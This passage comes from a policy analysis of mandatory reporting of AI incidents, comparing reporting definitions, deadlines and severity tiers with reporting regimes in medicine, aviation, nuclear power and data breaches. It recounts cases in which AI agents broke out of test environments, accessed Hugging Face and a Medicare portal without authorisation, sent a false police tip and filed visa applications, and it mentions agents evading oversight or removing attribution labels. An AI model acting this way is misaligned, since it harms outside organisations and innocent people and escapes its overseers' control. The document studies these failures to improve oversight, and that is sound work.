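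The definitions sort these cases very differently. The table compares their wording only, leaving aside dates, places and the laws' thresholds for models.

| Case | State laws | EU definition | Federal guidance | OpenAI's proposed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to California | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Visa applications | No; no injury or deception of the developer | Probably not; no serious harm | Probably, if the action was "significant" | No; the website was open to the public |
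| Philadelphia tip | No; no injury | Probably not; no serious harm | Probably, if the action was "significant" | No; sending a tip bypasses no security |
| Medicare portal | No; no injury | Depends on what the agent reached and the harm done | Yes, if nobody instructed it | Probably, if the portal held confidential records |

OpenAI's wording would cover break-ins like its own, but not these two Anthropic cases. An agent does not have to bypass any security to use an ordinary public website, but it can still waste police time or get an innocent person into trouble by doing so.

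The Philadelphia case also shows how much luck determines whether an incident must be reported under an injury requirement. If officers had acted on the tip and hurt someone, the developer might have had to report a loss of control causing bodily injury, even though the model would have done the same thing. Officials can learn as much about preventing the next incident from one in which no one is hurt.

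### When the clock starts

How strict a 72-hour deadline is depends on when the 72 hours begin. Hoefer uses the Philadelphia case to argue that there are at least three possible starting points: when the incident happens, when the company detects it, and when someone recognises its significance.

The false tip reached the police in July, and Anthropic detected it about two months later. The police criticised that delay. California's 15-day deadline would have allowed a report in early October if the incident had been reportable. New York's 72-hour deadline would shorten the reporting time by at most 12 days, far less than the time Anthropic took to detect the tip.

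Setting the deadline from the time of the incident would not solve this, since a company cannot report an incident it has not looked for and found. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' behaviour, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one incident for every 35,000 transcripts. If the deadline ran from detection, it would not have started for any of these incidents without the search, so a company that expects bad news has a reason not to search.

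The European code partly addresses this. Signatories must track relevant information about serious incidents, review sources such as police reports, news stories and incident databases, and make it easier for outsiders to report problems. They must also keep the records for at least five years. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the evidence is often scattered and easily lost by the time a company learns of a serious incident. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would similarly make a deadline based on detection more useful.

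In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's engineers saw the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until July. If the reporting deadline had been counted from when they saw the traffic rather than when they understood it, a report would have been due in May or June, while the agents were still active. But the engineers could have described only odd network activity, and officials might not have understood it any better than they did.

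The state laws handle this problem in slightly different ways:

- California counts from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean noticing the event or realising that it meets the definition.
- Illinois counts from when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company cannot gain time by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion.
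- New York uses the same test but adds a "determination" by the developer as an alternative starting point, which gives a reluctant company something to argue about.

American securities law also uses a recognition clock. Merken and Scarcella explain that public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they determine that it matters to investors. They must make that determination without unreasonable delay. A similar limit on delay would improve the AI laws, because a company could not postpone its deadline by putting off the determination.

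Officials would still need the dates to enforce the deadline. California's reporting form must include the date of the incident, but SB 53 does not require it to include the date the developer discovered it. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap. In the Medicare case, for example, a report giving only the June date would not show whether OpenAI had known for three months or three days when it told the government. Each agency could fix this by adding questions to its form about when the company first noticed something unusual and when it realised what had happened.

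### Immediate disclosure, and to whom

Hoefer recounts that in October the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any damage without delay. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The federal guidance came out the next day.

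"Immediately" is stricter than any of the state deadlines, but it also leaves open whether the time runs from the incident or from its detection. Anthropic could say that it told the Philadelphia police soon after detecting the false tip, while the police could say that they heard more than two months late. No statute backs the demand, but a company that sells to the government or fears new regulation will probably take it seriously, at least in cases it expects to become public.

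Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would create a legal duty to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It would cover much of what OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face, but it may not cover the visa applications, because a model can fill in the wrong form without trying to evade oversight.

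Information Age reports that Australia's government is also planning tougher AI rules. The Medicare case suggests that these should require developers to report intrusions by their agents. Australian privacy law already requires organisations to notify people of serious data breaches, but that duty falls on whoever holds the data. A portal's operator cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed, and the agent's developer may be the only one who knows about it.

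The American state laws do not solve this problem either, because their incident provisions require the developer to report to state officials but not to the organisation its agent broke into. The federal guidance recommends coordinating with affected parties. This should be a legal duty, because the victim can change passwords, check its records and warn its own users before a regulator has finished reading the report. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a company that discovers an intruding agent can report it to the state directly.

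### The case against a wide definition

A wide definition of a reportable incident could make the serious reports hard to find. If 1% of Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts had contained a minor breach of instructions, reporting them all would have produced 1,410 reports, only four of which described access to another organisation's systems. An official who spent half an hour on each would need about 18 working weeks to read them. Including near misses could add many more reports, since an agent may hit the same blocked connection hundreds of times in one test.

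Reports also take up developers' time, and inconsistent reports take up officials' time. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and that disclosures will be unreliable without common standards for describing incidents. They recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, and want the duty to report to extend beyond the developer, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what other people's copies do.

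Secrecy is a harder objection to answer. A candid report may explain which safeguard failed and how an agent got past it, which would help anyone planning an attack. A plaintiff or prosecutor may also learn from it what the company knew and when, as Hoefer notes. The state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, but that exemption does not necessarily protect them in a lawsuit. The European code treats a report as "not an admission of wrongdoing", but it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice, according to act legal.

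These objections are good reasons to limit what a company must send urgently and who may read it, but weaker reasons to leave out near misses altogether. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. A regulator could learn about these repeated problems from regular summaries, without reading a separate report on every blocked connection.

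Reporting rules usually use severity tiers to decide which incidents must be reported and how soon. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with the tiered deadlines in California and the European code. The federal guidance asks each organisation to set its own severity scores, so two companies could rate the same break-in differently. It leaves further work on the scores for the future.

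A company often has to choose the tier when it knows least about the incident. OpenAI would probably have given the unauthorised traffic in May a low score. A reluctant developer can also choose a low score deliberately and defend it as an honest mistake. Tiers would be harder to manipulate if they depended mainly on observable facts, as in this example:

| What happened | Deadline | Who must hear |
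|---|---|---|
| An agent is still acting outside the company without permission, or people are in danger | 24 hours | The regulator and anyone at risk |
| An agent acted on an outside person or system without permission, but has stopped | 72 hours | The regulator and whoever the agent affected |
| An agent crossed a limit but stayed inside the company | Quarterly summary | The regulator |

Under this scheme, Anthropic would have had 72 hours from detection to report the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip, even though neither caused serious harm. If OpenAI's traffic in May stayed inside the company, it would have appeared in a quarterly summary. The summary might have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, but an inspector would have had a record to ask about.

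The scheme would still produce some trivial reports, such as one about an agent that sent a stray email. A regulator could exempt common harmless cases as it learned about them. Developers and officials would also disagree about borderline cases, but it is much easier to check whether an agent acted on a system outside the company without permission than whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased".

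## How well mandatory reporting works

People who say that a reporting duty works may mean that companies report what they should, that someone learns from the reports, or that fewer people get hurt. A regulator can receive every report and read none of them, and harm can fall because technology improved, not because companies reported. AI reporting laws are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, transport, nuclear power and data security.

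### How many events go unreported

To find out how many events a reporting system misses, researchers need a second source that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report. In medicine, they can monitor patients and search their records. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the drug reactions found through intensive checks with those reported to the official system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

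Serious reactions were reported only slightly more often. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. The study found 674 cases over six years, and the national monitoring programme had received reports of 4% of them, or about 27.

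Doctors in many countries report drug reactions voluntarily and are often unsure whether the drug was to blame, so these figures reflect habit more than defiance of the law. American hospitals are a closer test, because Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, requires them to track harm to patients. The health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) reviewed the records of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, then asked the hospitals for their incident reports. According to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, the hospitals' systems had captured 14% of the harm. Staff had not thought another 61% was reportable, and the remaining 25% was of a kind they usually reported but hadn't reported this time. HealthExec's *OIG* adds that staff had reported only two of the 18 most serious events.

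The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that of 266 harm events at 154 hospitals, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems and another 16% were unclear. The earlier result was much worse, but the two aren't directly comparable because the later study also counted events that other surveillance systems had caught. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, which HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes largely to narrow definitions. California's AI law has the same weakness, with even narrower definitions.

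Hospitals had to report some patient harm events to Medicare's administrators or a state. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that 15 of the 94 events hospitals had captured fell under such a requirement, and that hospitals had reported five of those 15. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The hospitals already knew about all 15 events, so a failure to notice them doesn't explain the missing reports. Hospitals voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 events, or 9%. The legal duty may therefore have increased reporting, although the events it covered were probably more serious, and staff might have reported more of them anyway.

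### Cruise's incomplete crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), America's road-safety regulator, has required crash reports for vehicles with self-driving systems or advanced driver assistance since 2021. Under the version of its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* in force in 2023, a company had to report certain crashes within one day and update the report on the tenth day.

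On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, and it then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports, although the form asked for "post-crash details". Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

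NHTSA discovered the omission by watching a video it had requested from Cruise. Cruise had supplied the full recording on the same day as its first report, but its staff had also left the dragging out of a spoken summary to NHTSA that morning, and the relevant part of the video had failed to play. Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It later paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

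Cruise's $2 million in penalties was small for a business in which General Motors had invested billions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did far more damage when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. No American regulator can suspend a frontier AI developer's permit in the same way, because developers don't need one.

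Other manufacturers reported crashes late or were slow to learn of them. In September 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites investigators' findings that Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from the investigators after a month. Ford collected data from its cars for internal evaluation but had not designed the system to send crash data. Anthropic's two-month delay over the false police tip also suggests that companies have little to report if they don't build a way to notice incidents.

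The order has still given NHTSA a large body of evidence. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyses 1,493 crashes in which a self-driving system had been active in the 30 seconds beforehand.

### Why counts mislead

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share reported

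Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together how much AI is used, how often it causes incidents and what share of those incidents is reported. Suppose that AI agents cause 1,000 incidents in one year and developers report 10% of them. The next year, use of the agents doubles, but they cause only 500 incidents, of which developers report 40%. Reported incidents would double from 100 to 200, even though actual incidents halved and incidents per use fell by three-quarters.

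| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent use | 1 million | 2 million |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 500 |
| Incidents per million hours | 1,000 | 250 |
| Share reported | 10% | 40% |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |

The number of reports doubles even though the number of incidents halves and the incident rate per hour falls by three-quarters. A legislator who saw only the bottom row would conclude that agents had become twice as dangerous, and might punish the companies for reporting more honestly.

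A regulator therefore needs to know how much developers use their agents. NHTSA cautions that its crash data are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the miles they travel, which only the manufacturers know. Its settlement with Cruise filled this gap for one company by requiring regular reports of miles driven. California collects both collisions and mileage from companies that test self-driving cars on public roads, so Abraham and colleagues could use the state's figures to check a database built from news stories. The state laws on frontier AI don't require incident reports to include a comparable measure of use.

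An inspector can estimate the share of incidents a developer reports by searching the records independently, as the medical researchers did. If the search finds 20 incidents and the developer had reported eight of them, the estimated reporting rate is 40%. Rare incidents require a very large search. Anthropic found about one unauthorised intrusion per 35,000 test transcripts. At that rate, an inspector would need about 700,000 transcripts to find 20, so software would have to do most of the searching.

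### Learning from close calls

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots about the approach, but nobody warned the pilots at TWA.

The FAA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and others voluntarily report mistakes and hazards. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over receiving the reports. Its analysts remove names before sharing anything. The FAA waives the fine or suspension for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five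 years. The waiver excludes accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence, and the FAA can still record the violation.

The system has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust whoever receives the report. It is weaker evidence that the system made flying safer, because aviation improved in many other ways at the same time and there was no comparable country without such a system. Accidents are covered by separate, compulsory rules.

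Nuclear operators have to report a wide range of faults, but a reported fault can still recur at another plant if no one passes on the warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water, but found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor survived because it was running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at higher power could be disastrous, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also knew about the event. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC clearly warned the operators of similar plants. Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators there also cut back the cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

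The NRC then set up an office to analyse operating experience. Its analysts take a reported fault and estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already failed. Suppose a fault disables one pump, the remaining pump fails once in 1,000 demands and an independent backup fails once in 100. The probability of core damage is then 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The NRC counts any event with a probability of at least one in a million as an accident precursor, so this fault would qualify, and analysts could compare it with others. Analysts can't yet make this estimate for an escaped AI agent, because nobody knows how often the remaining safeguards would fail.

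### Whether harm falls

Laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches provide one of the few good tests of whether reporting reduces harm. California's took effect in 2003, and other states followed at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, compared states before and after they adopted such laws, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. It estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

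The study measured identity theft by consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, so its results depend on how many victims reported the crime. If breach notices prompted more victims to complain, the true reduction was larger than the measured 6.1%. The effect is modest either way, but few reporting systems have a measured reduction in harm.

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. With about 770 patients in each sample, the margin of error on the change is more than four percentage points, so the two-point fall could easily be chance. Limited follow-up may help explain why harm persisted. Of the 48 captured events with enough information, hospitals investigated 17, and 11 led to improvements. If those 48 were typical of the 94 captured events, only about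 22 of the original 266 events, or 8%, led to improvements.

One plausible reason for the difference is who received the information. A breach notice goes to people who can cancel a card or freeze their credit, while a hospital's report may go to an office that decides not to investigate. If this explains the difference, the breach laws are evidence for requiring AI developers to warn the organisations their agents affect.

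### What carries over to frontier AI

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ. Researchers can also learn from a policy that worked for reactors but would fail for AI.

Removing names from reports protects pilots better than it would protect AI companies. An American pilot who reports a missed instruction is one of several hundred thousand, so removing the name makes the report anonymous. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which one wrote a detailed report. Individual engineers could still benefit from a reporting channel like NASA's if their reports did not identify them to their employer.

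Aviation analysts see the same mistake many times, but frontier developers may have only a few serious incidents a year, each unlike the last, so officials will learn more from investigating individual cases in depth than from counting them. Secrecy makes these investigations harder. A plane crash leaves wreckage and witnesses, whereas the evidence of an AI agent escaping its limits inside a company may consist entirely of logs that the company controls.

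Companies can still learn from each other's disclosures. Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found intrusions it had missed. Developers use similar methods to build and test agents, so a weakness in one company's test environment is a good reason to check another's. Lessons about isolating test machines should also remain useful as models change.

### The AI record so far

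There is no public count from which to judge the AI laws. California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, and the European Union's rules set no similar date for publishing totals. The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed, which means seven at most. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed incident information sharing and evidence collection as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

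The public learned of the 2026 incidents through channels other than mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, credits independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by the developers and the companies their agents had breached. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the best-known case. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. The agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw.

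OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the law did not require an outside investigation or oblige the company to share the lessons with other developers. Even a compulsory report to an American state might have contained little information. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require hardly more than a date and a short summary. They list details officials would have needed, such as how secure the test environment was, how strongly the prompts pushed the agents to succeed, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether anything similar had happened before.

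The European Commission may soon get such answers if it opens the formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that it was reportedly planning in early December. It can demand documents and evaluate models itself, so it would not have to rely on what the companies volunteer. But an investigation might also discourage other companies from volunteering information, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their agents' break-ins before the Commission began asking questions, and a rival that kept quiet might so far have escaped notice.

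### Candour and liability

Hoefer warns that candour makes an incident report useful but can also help someone suing the company. According to a note from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, product liability may make it harder for companies even to collect incidents. Many companies instead keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

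Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits, penalties and lost business. Hiding it would cost the same amount plus a $1 million fine, but only if someone found out. With a 20% chance of discovery, hiding the incident would cost 0.2 × $21 million = $4.2 million on average, so a developer that cares only about money would not report it.

To make reporting cheaper than hiding with a single measure, legislators would have to raise the fine above $80 million, or inspectors would have to raise the chance of discovery above 95%. A safe harbour, which reduces the legal consequences for companies that report, would have to cut the $20 million cost of reporting by almost 80%. The measures work much better together. If inspectors and preserved logs raised the chance of discovery to 60%, hiding would cost $12.6 million on average, and the safe harbour would only have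 to cut the cost of reporting by just under 40%.

Safe harbours can shield negligence. A developer that tested dangerous agents carelessly could file a prompt report and avoid paying the people it had harmed, and its competitors would learn that they could do the same. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* supports safe harbours alongside penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Those penalties would deter misreporting, but they wouldn't apply to a developer that honestly reported its own negligent conduct.

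Aviation deals with that problem by keeping the protection narrow. The FAA's waiver covers unintentional violations, not accidents, and removes the regulator's penalty without affecting anyone's right to sue. Nobody may use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the underlying facts remain available to victims. An AI law could similarly protect a company's analysis of why its agent misbehaved without protecting the logs of what the agent did.

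### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses. The crash near Dulles and the accident at Three Mile Island strongly support this, because each followed a close call from which other operators could have learned what to avoid. The hospital figures are a reason to hire analysts at the same time, since reports don't prevent much if nobody investigates them.

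It also recommends that the rules cover training, evaluation and internal use. California's rules for self-driving cars are a good precedent because they require collision reports from companies that are still testing their vehicles. The Hugging Face incident happened before OpenAI had released one of the models involved, so a rule limited to released models would have missed part of it.

The case for independently investigating serious incidents and near misses is even stronger. Hospitals left to themselves investigated only about a third of the events they had recorded, and NHTSA discovered Cruise's omission because it could look at the video. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also proposed an independent agency for AI incidents. The NTSB is a good model because it can't fine anyone and did not write the rules that may have failed. An AI equivalent would need the power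 to demand logs and interview staff, and enough expertise to understand both.

More reliable attribution, meaning a way to tell whose agent did something, has less evidence behind it. It is needed because the victim of a break-in can't warn a developer it can't identify. Agents could carry labels, as cars carry number plates, but an agent that gets past its developer's controls might also remove its label. Developers could make labels harder to remove by routing all their agents' traffic through registered network addresses, although an agent that broke out of the network altogether would still be hard to trace.

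Of the seven, rules requiring developers to preserve certain data probably bring the most benefit for the burden they impose. Cruise's video allowed NHTSA to correct a false account, and stored logs would let an inspector estimate how many incidents a developer had failed to report. The logs would take up storage space and create some risk to users' privacy, so the law should limit how long companies keep them and who may read them.

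GovAI proposes only to pilot safe harbours, and the evidence supports little more than that. The aviation system shows that limited immunity encourages individuals to admit small mistakes, but it is unclear whether it would persuade a company to admit an expensive one. A pilot could start with near misses, which leave no victims to compensate, and withdraw the protection from any developer that reported late or left out something important. Inspectors could then use the logs to check whether participants reported a larger share of their incidents than before.

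The remaining recommendation is that developers write plans to fix what went wrong, officials check that the plans are carried out, and the industry shares the lessons. Among the hospital events that could be followed up, fewer than a quarter led to any improvement, so an otherwise sound reporting law could most easily fail at this stage. American transport law requires the Department of Transportation to reply to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses one. A similar duty would not force developers to accept an investigator's advice, but they would have to explain any refusal in writing by a deadline.
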